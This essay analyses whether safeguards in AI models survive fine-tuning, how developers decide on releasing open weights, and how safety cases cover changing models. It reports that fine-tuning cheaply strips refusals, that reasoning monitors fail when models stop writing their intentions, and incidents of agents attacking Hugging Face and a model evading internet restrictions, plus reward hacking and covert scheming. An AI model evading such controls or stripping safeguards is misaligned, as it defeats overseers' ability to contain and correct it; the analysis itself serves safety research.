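Most people who fine-tune a model are not trying to make it harmful, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data can weaken its refusals anyway. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore distinguish security, which assumes a motivated attacker, from safety, which does not. A user who damages a model by accident doesn't search for the fastest way to remove its safeguards, rescale the weights or add layers, so a safeguard that holds under ordinary fine-tuning settings is enough for safety, even if an expert could undo it.

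The safeguard still has to last through ordinary fine-tuning. A user with 10,000 examples, eight per update, makes 1,250 updates in one pass, many more than the 66 to 126 that undid TAR. Harmless data usually does less damage than harmful data, so TAR might hold for longer, but its recovery times alone don't establish that.

SpecDef lasts longer at high settings because it stops training altogether. This would prevent users from removing safeguards by accident, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest it might also protect against training that rewards unsafe behavior, such as reward hacking. But it also blocks harmless training, so it suits models that people will run unchanged, not ones they want to adapt. The researchers hope later methods can slow training only on particular kinds of data.

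Resistant weights may be more useful behind a fine-tuning interface than in a published model. The provider chooses the training method, learning rate and maximum number of updates, and customers can't rescale the stored weights, so the provider could keep fine-tuning within the range where it has tested the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues did not study this setting, because their attacker has unrestricted access to the weights. The provider would still have to check that customers can train the protected model for legitimate work.

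Filtering protects against accidents in a different way. If a user unintentionally removes a filtered model's refusals, the model may comply with a dangerous request but will know less about the subject. The reanalysis gives some idea of how much less. The filtered model, as released, scored 14.7 points lower on the test questions than the unfiltered one after both had trained directly on the subject. A user fine-tuning a model to summarize meetings wouldn't rescale it first, so the advantage would remain. The protection covers only the subjects that the developer filtered out.

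## Deciding whether to release the weights

Current safeguards can slow down an attacker who has a model's weights, but they can't stop a determined one. The decision whether to publish the weights is therefore the developer's last firm control over what others make from the model.

### What publication changes

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded or made anyone switch.

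Releasing the weights also removes the protections that surround a closed model. Companies that serve closed models filter prompts and responses, check who their customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. People who run a model on their own computers can switch off the filters, and they have no account for the developer to close. Only the safeguards trained into the weights remain, and a short round of fine-tuning can undo much of that training.

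Once the weights are public, the reachable models include any that someone can make from them with the data, methods and money they have now or acquire later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts these people into four groups: ordinary users who run models unchanged, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organizations with resources comparable to the developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. So the developer has to consider the budget of the most capable person willing to share a modified model, which may be far larger than a typical user's. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

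### The evidence a release could require

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning, even if the released version refuses to help. They also want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than closed ones, because more people can modify them and nobody can supervise their use.

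Developers would have to simulate a wide range of tampering before release, including fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging with other models and direct changes to internal activity. Auditors would need full access to the weights. If the developer changed the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the release plan, it would have to retest the affected parts. The results would place the model in one of three zones.

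| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model and for modified versions of it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a line set in advance for a particular danger, such as biological threats | Suspend the release |

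The condition for the green zone covers the reachable models, so behavioral tests of the released version aren't enough to meet it. But the framework gives no numbers, and developers have to judge holistically the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it, the settings in which they would run it, and society's capacity to absorb the harm. Two developers could apply the framework honestly to the same model and choose different zones.

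Tse and colleagues also describe simulated tampering as a way to find tighter upper limits on what an attacker could extract. Che and colleagues' experiments support this for attacks that use only prompts, but a tester's failed attempts at fine-tuning don't establish a limit on what other fine-tuning could do.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Tse and colleagues cite, calls tamper-resistant training promising but hard to achieve robustly. A developer could therefore assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and not count on them when deciding whether to release the weights.

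### Assuming that fine-tuning succeeds

This assumption simplifies the decision. If an attacker can raise compliance to nearly 100%, dangerous capability as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines it depends almost entirely on what the model knows. The developer then has to find out what a fully compliant version of the model could help someone do, and doesn't have to estimate how long refusals will last. If that is very little, the developer can publish the weights even though the refusals are easy to remove.

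But fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, so testing a version with its refusals removed is not enough, as OpenAI recognized with gpt-oss. A developer that tested only such a version would have to show separately that further training could not add much to the model's skills.

Judging a model by its abilities works best for harms that require rare expertise. Almost any capable language model can write threatening messages, so a developer that judged models only by ability would have to withhold all of them or ignore the problem. As another example, Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For such harms, the developer has to ask how much its release would add to what people can already do, and whether safeguards would still discourage people who won't bother to remove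 them.

### The ratings of Muse Glimmer

In August 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights distilled from its larger Muse Spark. According to the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Glimmer is too weak to fall under Meta's rules on frontier models, but the company's safety team still assessed its risks in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the model. The team rated all three risks "moderate or lower" and marked the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control as "inferred". It had given Muse Spark 1.0 the same rating for those two risks, and it considered Glimmer broadly weaker.

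Meta tested Glimmer directly in chemistry and biology. It could not have relied on the larger model's rating, because it considered Muse Spark 1.0 "high risk" in this area without mitigations. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the larger model's scores on the same six benchmarks, which cover scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The table compares those scores with the model card's figures for Glimmer and two open-weight models from other companies: Gemma4-31B, which is about Glimmer's size, and the much larger Kimi K3.

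| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5% | 50.6% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| HPCT | 52.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| VCT | 37.0% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
| WMDP-Bio | 86.5% | 85.9% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| WMDP-Chem | 75.2% | 80.5% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |

Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 and Muse Spark 1.0 on all six and beat Gemma4-31B on two. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. The scores are reasonable evidence about the model as released. The comparison with Kimi K3 is also relevant to modified versions, since an attacker could fine-tune Kimi K3 instead. But an attacker with modest hardware could not fine-tune Kimi K3, and the model card includes no test of Glimmer after fine-tuning.

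The inferred cyber rating needs a longer argument. Let *C*(θ) be a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and *T* the level at which Meta would call it high risk. Meta's reasoning is

*C*(Glimmer) < *C*(Muse Spark 1.0) < *T*.

For published weights, the developer needs to know that *C*(*U*(Glimmer)) < *T* for every modification *U* within an attacker's budget. If fine-tuning can add at most *g* points to Glimmer's score, this holds when *C*(Glimmer) + *g* < *T*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *T* is 70 and Muse Spark 1.0 scores 60. If Glimmer scores 40, its rating holds after any fine-tuning that adds less than 30 points, but if it scores 58, a gain of 12 overturns the rating. Glimmer is weaker than Muse Spark 1.0 in both cases, so knowing that it is weaker isn't enough to tell whether its rating would hold after fine-tuning. A tester also needs Glimmer's score and an estimate of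 *g*, and the model card gives neither for cyberattacks.

Muse Spark 1.0 seems to have been close to the threshold for high cyber risk. Meta built version 1.1 on version 1.0 and reported in July 2026 that it could no longer rule out a high cyber risk before mitigations. The share of Cybench hacking puzzles solved at the first attempt had risen from 65.4% to 92.9%, and the score on CyberGym, another test of hacking ability, had risen from 43.5% to 59.0%. Version 1.1 still solved under 1% of the tasks in two harder tests. If further training of version 1.0 produced these gains, training can push a model from this family across the threshold, though Meta has more resources than nearly any attacker.

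Other evidence suggests that the inference is probably right. OpenAI spent heavily on training gpt-oss to hack and gained almost nothing. Dangerous capability also tends to grow with model size, and Glimmer is much smaller than the model it was compared with. A direct test would still have been cheap. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough to fine-tune Glimmer with LoRA, and eight are enough to fine-tune all its weights on example answers, which both Meta and attackers can afford.

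When Meta tested Glimmer in everyday uses such as chatbots, it included filters on prompts and responses, and it recommends that others add such protections. The results therefore apply to the model with filters, but anyone with the files can run it without them.

The same questions matter more for Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October 2026. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes it as the successor to version 1.1. Meta had reduced the risks of version 1.1 partly by tracking patterns of use over time and deterring repeat offenders, which it can't do with a published model. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people can modify it, and that the model met the company's release criteria. The extra training is weak evidence by itself that a modified model would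 be safe, because fine-tuning tends to remove its effects. On the day of release, PyTorch announced tools for fine-tuning the model on examples and with reinforcement learning. A test of the model after hostile fine-tuning would be stronger evidence, but Mint does not report whether the criteria required one.

### The case for publishing

Much of what researchers know about modification comes from open-weight models. Nearly all the experiments on rescaling, compression and tamper resistance needed the weights, and Golechha and colleagues used open models to check Anthropic's findings on reward hacking. Research on how models work internally often needs the weights too. Casper and colleagues, who spend most of their paper on risks, say that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Outsiders can also check whether a published model behaves as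 its developer claims, and attack it with the same tools real attackers would use.

Publishing the weights also benefits users. A hospital or a law firm can run a model on its own computers without sending confidential documents to another company, and people with poor internet connections can use it offline. Communities can adapt a model to languages or professions that the developer neglected, and security teams can adapt one to look for flaws in their own software without depending on a few providers. Because publication is irreversible, a user who keeps the published file unchanged will still have the weights that passed the test, whereas the provider of a closed model can change or withdraw it at any time.

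Open weights also limit the power of the largest companies, because a start-up that builds on a published model avoids most of the cost of pretraining. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued against concentrating advanced AI in a few companies. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the additional risk of publishing the weights.

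Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. If a new model only matches several that are already public, withholding it denies honest users its benefits and barely hinders an attacker, who can fine-tune one of the others. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Glimmer just behind Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model of similar size, and about level with Kimi K2.5, which has 33 times as many weights. Glimmer therefore added little to the abilities available to a well-equipped attacker. However, it is much cheaper to run and modify than Kimi K2.5, so its release would have been a large change if Qwen3.6 27B had not already been available.

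A fair comparison requires testers to fine-tune the existing models as thoroughly as the new one. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. The baseline can also rise with each release. If each new model is allowed to exceed the best public model by two points on some test of dangerous ability, ten releases can raise the public level by 20 points. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Closed models are a poor baseline because their providers can filter requests and ban users.

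### The case for waiting

A developer can publish a closed model later, but it can't close a published one. If it is unsure how dangerous the model is, waiting preserves both choices. Suppose that publishing brings a benefit of *b* per month beyond what restricted access would bring, and that a delay of *m* months has a probability *q* of revealing a danger serious enough to stop the release. If stopping would prevent harm *H*, waiting is worthwhile when

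*qH* > *bm*.

Much of the disagreement over release concerns these quantities. Supporters of publishing think *b* is large and *H* is small, because similar models are already public or soon will be. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that remains roughly right, withholding a frontier model delays public access to its abilities by about a year at most. The delay could still be valuable if defenders use it, for example to find and fix software flaws before attackers have the same tools.

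The value of *q* depends on what the developer does while it waits. Offering the model through an ordinary interface shows how it handles untested inputs, but shows little about modified versions. To learn about those, the developer has to let outsiders fine-tune the model or give auditors the weights under controlled conditions. A staged release that only offers the model through an interface for a few months could therefore barely reduce the main uncertainty about publishing the weights.

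Tse and colleagues recommend staged release for models in the yellow zone and cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Because of the model's potential for misuse, Z.AI first gave it to vetted security partners for controlled tests. It then widened access and opened a programming interface, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The example shows that a company competing in the open-weight market can delay a release. It is weaker evidence that the delay made anyone safer, since the account comes from the developer and ends with full publication.

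Developers can also give approved researchers access to a model's weights without publishing them. This keeps many of the benefits for research and outside scrutiny, but few of the benefits for privacy, competition or local adaptation. The restriction also fails completely if one recipient shares the weights. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a model whose fine-tuned versions would substantially increase people's ability to cause mass harm, but they are hard to justify for a model that is well behind several public ones.

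### The modifier's responsibility

One view is that a modified model is a new model, and that whoever modified it should test it and be responsible for it. The modifier knows the new training data and the intended use, and can test the finished version, while the original developer may not know it exists. If developers were responsible for everything strangers did with their weights, few would publish any. The rule makes sense for a bank that fine-tunes a model to answer its customers, and evidence that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals strengthens the case for it.

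The European Union has adopted a version of this rule. As Tse and colleagues summarize it, a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest treating a modification as significant if it used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

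That threshold is very high for the changes that matter most to safety. For a given model, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, someone fine-tuning all its weights would reach the threshold after about 5 trillion. An attacker who makes ten passes over 100 harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each processes one million tokens, one five-millionth of that amount, and this can be enough to remove most refusals. The threshold is only indicative, and the underlying rule about systemic risk could in principle cover a small change with large effects. But a modifier who relied on the number alone would conclude that removing a model's safeguards does not make them a new provider.

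California's legislature divided the responsibility differently in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep these models and their derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A fine-tuned copy would have remained a derivative of the original unless the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, in which case it would have counted as a new covered model. The original developer would have shared responsibility for the smaller modifications that fall below the European threshold. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of their use.

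California's SB 53, enacted in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. It does not include SB 1047's duty of care for derivatives made by others. European rules require more before release. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of open-weight models with systemic risk must evaluate and attack their models, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. In China, a national standards committee has asked developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, state which uses they prohibit, and tell users what security responsibilities they take on when they download a model. None of these measures settles who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm, which Tse and colleagues treat as an open question.

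The new-model view also depends on finding the modifier. A company that sells a fine-tuned model is identifiable, but a person who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result under a pseudonym may not be. Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions often disappear when people upload modified copies, and that methods for tracing a copy to its source can be defeated with some effort. Hosting platforms can remove dangerous versions or check who downloads them, but only on their own servers.

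Even if whoever modifies a model is responsible for the result, the developer still has to decide whether to release the weights. The developer can reasonably expect a bank to test its own chatbot, but cannot expect the same of someone who wants a harmful model. Before publishing the weights, the developer can still consider what that person could do with them.

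## Safety cases for models that will change

A developer that releases a model, or keeps training it, needs to give reasons to think it is safe that other people can check. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. British regulations of 1992 require them for offshore installations, and evidence from 2014 suggests that three quarters of the country's military aircraft had a safety case written in the same standard notation.

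A safety case has four parts. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept, for example that a model cannot help an amateur break into a company's network. The evidence is what the developer has observed, such as test scores. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The assumptions are conditions that the argument depends on but the evidence does not establish, for example that the test tasks are no harder than a real break-in. Developers usually split a large claim into smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest.

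Developers can easily attach evidence to a claim without giving the argument that connects them. Feakins and colleagues find this fault in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a template for cyberattack risks from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The template rests its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence. A test score can support that claim only if the people who run the model run the tested version, or one that is no more dangerous. If the developer writes the argument down, a reviewer can see this condition and ask whether it holds.

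### Where each kind of argument depends on the weights

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument in the order developers would need them as AI becomes more powerful. The simplest, an inability argument, concludes that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. To build one with the cyber template, the developer identifies risk models (ways the system could contribute to harm), derives proxy tasks that stand in for them, chooses the test settings, and connects the results to the claim. If the risk is an amateur breaking into a network, the proxy task might be breaking into a simulated one, and the settings would include the model's tools and the number of attempts.

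The assumption that the weights stay unchanged comes from the choice of settings. If the model fails a test, the developer infers that an amateur using it would fail too. That inference holds only if the tester had at least the amateur's means, and an ordinary test doesn't include fine-tuning, which some amateurs can do. Fine-tuning might teach the model a new skill, or it might remove refusals that a tester mistook for ignorance, a mistake a tester could have made with gpt-oss-120b. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) counts publishing the weights as a kind of deployment, so the realistic settings for an open-weight model include people who retrain it. A developer that fine-tunes the model before testing it can extend an inability argument to some of those settings.

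In a control argument, a developer grants that the model could do harm but argues that the measures around it would prevent this. These measures differ in how much they depend on the weights. A sandbox without an internet connection confines a model whatever its values, so training that changes the values does not weaken the sandbox, though training that improves the model's hacking might. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning works only while the model writes down what it intends, and training can change that. Braun and colleagues' work on linear networks suggests that monitors of internal activity may need recalibrating after an update even if the model's answers stay the same. Refusals are the most fragile measure because the weights produce them. The provider's other measures still apply when a customer fine-tunes a closed model, but not when someone downloads the weights.

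The third kind, a trustworthiness argument, concludes that the model would behave well even though it could cause substantial harm. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not give the models an incentive to do this, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

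Suppose OpenAI then trains one of these models further. The record of internal use covers only the old weights. Apollo would have to repeat the tests and check whether the reasoning still reveals bad intentions. Only the claim about incentives could be assessed before the new run begins, by reviewing its data and rewards. Even that review could miss something, since training on harmless-looking number sequences can pass on a teacher model's preferences.

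Clymer and colleagues' last kind of safety argument is deference, in which credible AI advisors declare a system safe. Modifying either the system or the advisor can weaken this argument, because the advice covers only the weights the advisor examined, and the developer's reasons for trusting the advisor cover only the weights the advisor had when the developer assessed it.

### From "it failed every test" to a claim about modified models

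A developer might argue: "The model failed every dangerous-capability test, so it is safe to release." Written out, this argument has three premises.

1. The model failed every test.
2. The tests brought out the model's full ability.
3. A model that fails these tests cannot cause the harm in question.

Even if all three are true, they show only that the tested model cannot cause the harm. People may run modified versions after the release, so the argument also needs the premise that no model made from the tested one can cause the harm. This premise is trivially true for a frozen closed system as long as nobody steals the weights, but the developer of an open-weight model has to supply evidence for it.

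Suppose that a developer plans to publish a model's weights and worries that the model could help novices make biological weapons. It could replace "safe to release" with a narrower claim, in which the numbers here are invented:

*No model that a skilled team makes from these weights by fine-tuning, pruning, or merging with another public model, using at most $1 million of computing and methods public on the release date, will solve more than 50% of a stated set of laboratory troubleshooting tasks.*

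Each part needs its own evidence, and each can fail in its own way.

| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Named modifications | Worst-case attempts with each, including methods that have raised scores on other models | Someone passes 50% with a listed method that the testers used badly |
| Budget of $1 million | Scores at several levels of spending, with the cost of data and failed runs | Someone passes 50% for less |
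| Threshold of 50% | Reasons, recorded before the tests, why a model below it would give novices little help | Novices do the real work with help from a model that scores 45% |
| Choice of tasks | Tests with refusals removed and good tools supplied, and a review by biologists | The tasks omit a skill that matters, or the model did worse because it recognized a test |

Testing at several levels of spending also shows how much room the claim has. Say that the developer's best modified versions solve 31% of the tasks after $10,000 of computing, 36% after $100,000 and 41% after $1 million. Each tenfold increase in spending adds five points. If a score stands at *s* after spending *c* and rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase, it reaches the threshold *T* at a cost of

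*c* × 10^((*T* − *s*)/*b*) = $1 million × 10^((50 − 41)/5) ≈ $63 million.

An attacker with $1 million therefore falls well short of the threshold on the day of release. But computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. If a dollar buys twice as much effective training every year, $1 million will be enough in about six years to match what $63 million buys today, which is the current cost of reaching the threshold. A new method that adds five points at every level of spending would lower that cost to about $6.3 million and cut the six years to less than three. These estimates extend a straight line through three points far beyond the data, which is weak support for a forecast, so a cautious developer would rely on the claim for much less time than they imply.

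### What a developer can claim in four settings

The same model can need a different case in each setting, because the set of models that people might run is different.

| Setting | Claim that the developer can support | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen closed system | The served model fails at less than a stated rate on a stated population of inputs | Tests of the exact configuration on the servers, a check that the test inputs resemble real ones, and security against theft of the weights |
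| Compressed versions | Every version on a list fails at less than that rate | The same tests on each version, with the allowed chance of error divided among them |
| Further training by the developer | The next run will stay contained, and no checkpoint will reach more users without its own tests | Results from smaller runs, a review of the new data and rewards, attacks on the sandbox with strong checkpoints, and tests that resemble the training tasks |
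| Open weights | No model that others make by named modifications within a stated budget will pass a harm threshold | Worst-case fine-tuning by several methods and at several budgets, an equally thorough attempt on existing models, and a threshold fixed in advance |

A fine-tuning interface falls between the closed and open settings. A developer that publishes weights has to predict which modifications strangers will make, but a provider with a fine-tuning interface can limit customers to the modifications on its list and test each customer's model before serving it. The safety claim still needs evidence about hidden triggers, such as secret phrases that change the model's behavior.

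### Keeping a case up to date

In the industries that invented it, a safety case covers a system's whole life, from early design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI literature has mostly dropped this idea. Clymer and colleagues, for example, apply their framework to a "deployment window" and say it could also be adapted to decisions about continuing training. The resulting argument is that a system is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it at the end. An aircraft maker couldn't argue this way, because although it tests engines against bird strikes, its main argument is that engineers made particular decisions throughout the design to reduce the chance of an accident.

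The evidence on modification strengthens their criticism. Testers can learn things about a model's weights from its history that its outputs do not show. A tester who saw only clean answers about acacia trees could not have foreseen the effect of the next update, but one who knew about the first round of fine-tuning would have had a reason to test the two rounds together. Feakins and colleagues also object to Hilton and colleagues' proposal to write separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because the stages affect one another. For example, fine-tuned models tend to recover what they learned in pretraining.

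Careful development is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for an aircraft. Engineers can often calculate how a design decision affects the strength of a wing, but AI developers usually can't calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's behavior. Two training runs that differ only in random seed can produce quite different rates of misconduct. A safety case for an AI model will therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model than aerospace engineers would accept.

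The critique also contains little about people who modify a model after release. Feakins and colleagues give a simplified example about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, in which developers can't remove all dangerous material from the training data. They reduce the risk with human feedback, then reduce what remains with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Both measures change the weights, and fine-tuning can undo much of the effect of such training. The remaining risk may be small in a closed system, but if the developer publishes the weights, the safety case has to treat removal of these safeguards as a separate hazard.

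Feakins and colleagues stress that safety cases are dynamic documents and warn against turning their arguments into fixed rules. To keep a case current, a developer can record what each piece of evidence depends on. After a round of reinforcement learning, the old results on refusals and honesty no longer count, because they depended on the old weights. A successful test of the sandbox still counts unless the model has become better at hacking than whoever attacked the sandbox. A review of the old training data remains valid for that data but doesn't cover the new data. Safety engineers already keep hazard logs, which track the hazards that need attention. A developer could link each entry to the checkpoint and tests behind it, and so see immediately after an update which claims had lost their support.

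### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Until 2026, most discussion of AI safety cases was about releasing models. OpenAI applied the idea to training after its agents attacked Hugging Face and an internal research model later got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

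When a developer writes a safety case for a training run, the model whose safety matters most does not exist yet, so nobody can test it. One substitute is to test smaller training runs. In August, OpenAI had kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and check its safeguards. But some behaviors may appear only at larger scale, so the case also has to rely on measures that would work even if the new model turned out to be unsafe.

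OpenAI's guidelines reflect this. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's (卜淑情) account for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes three technical parts. For alignment, people and AI agents review the training data and repair environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. For containment, OpenAI strengthens the sandboxes and the infrastructure around them, and keeps unalterable records of agents' actions. For monitoring, the system raises alerts about known kinds of misbehavior, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

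The guidelines also require another member of the team to look for gaps in the case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI is to activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

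This last rule, an expiry condition, is the most useful part of the proposal for a model that keeps changing. It ends the safety case whenever a stated kind of discovery is made. Applying it takes judgment, though. According to Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026), OpenAI restarted frontier training on October 1 with extra safeguards. On October 22, the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Someone has to decide whether such flaws invalidate the case or only call for repairs, and that person may have a strong interest in continuing.

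The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) notes that the September guidelines left out internal and external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process for all stages. A model needs one safety review before employees can use it and another before it reaches the public. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the safety case begins mainly as a control argument and becomes more of a trustworthiness argument. The alignment evidence therefore has to be strongest when the model leaves its sandbox, and it has to come from the weights being deployed. Results from a checkpoint a few hundred updates earlier would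 not be enough, because further training has changed behavior quickly in experiments.

Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) but doubted that even the full list of measures would add up to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about arguments by enumeration, which are a particular problem when weights change because a list of known kinds of misbehavior comes from earlier models. He would also count attempted misbehavior as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That change makes sense for a safety case that has to cover the next model, because a blocked attempt shows what the model tends to do and the next version may be better at it.

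Outsiders will be able to check part of this. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other assessors, who can receive checkpoints and training data. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Mowshowitz notes that this access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. It is still much more than most outside testers get. With checkpoints and training data, assessors can examine reasons to expect a behavior to last as well as the behavior itself.

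### Claims that nobody can prove

A skeptic could accept all of this for closed systems and still reject the open-weight claim. Nobody can test every model that others could make, and a cleverer attempt could succeed where earlier ones failed. A formal document might then make a guess look like a result. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", meaning a case that only approves a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticized safety cases for their effect on how people reason and, as Feakins and colleagues report, would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence.

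A safety case can't prove that a model will stay safe after it changes, but safety cases in other industries don't offer proof either. A nuclear plant always carries some risk of a spill. British regulators ask operators to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the gain. A named owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A claim can be worth making without proof if readers can see what it covers and what would show it to be false.

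The comparison with nuclear power is limited, though, because pipes don't fail on purpose, while a person who wants a harmful model will try one method after another and share whatever works. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate, and a case for open weights needs both because it has to cover accidents and attacks.

Developers can avoid claiming too much about a model that will change by limiting the claim to named modifications and a budget, stating conditions under which it expires, or retesting the changed model. In the biology example, suppose that a year after release researchers publish a training method that adds five points at every level of spending. The limited claim is still true, since it covered only methods public on the release date, but people can no longer use it to judge how dangerous the weights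 are. With an expiry condition, such as the appearance of a method that clearly beats the listed ones, they would know to stop relying on the claim. To find out how dangerous the weights are now, the developer has to apply the new method to them. If computing has also become twice as effective for the money, the straight line predicts a score of about 47.5% for $1 million. If the retest agrees, the developer can renew the claim, but the remaining margin would last less than two years at the same rate of progress.

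Retesting is the strongest of the three when the tester has the actual modified model and some control over its use. It needs no forecast of what others will do. However, it can happen only after the change, and if the weights are published, the developer can retest only the modifications it knows about or can imitate. A bounded claim is less exact but is available before release, when the developer can still act on it. An expiry condition takes almost no work to add to either, but its value depends on what happens when it is met. OpenAI can pause a run, but the publisher of an open model can do little more than warn people.

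An open-weight model's margin at release therefore has to last until other public models would be just as useful to an attacker. A margin that would probably last three years may be enough if the developer expects equally capable public models within two. The same test results support a weaker case for publishing the model if the developer expects it to remain the strongest one available for longer.
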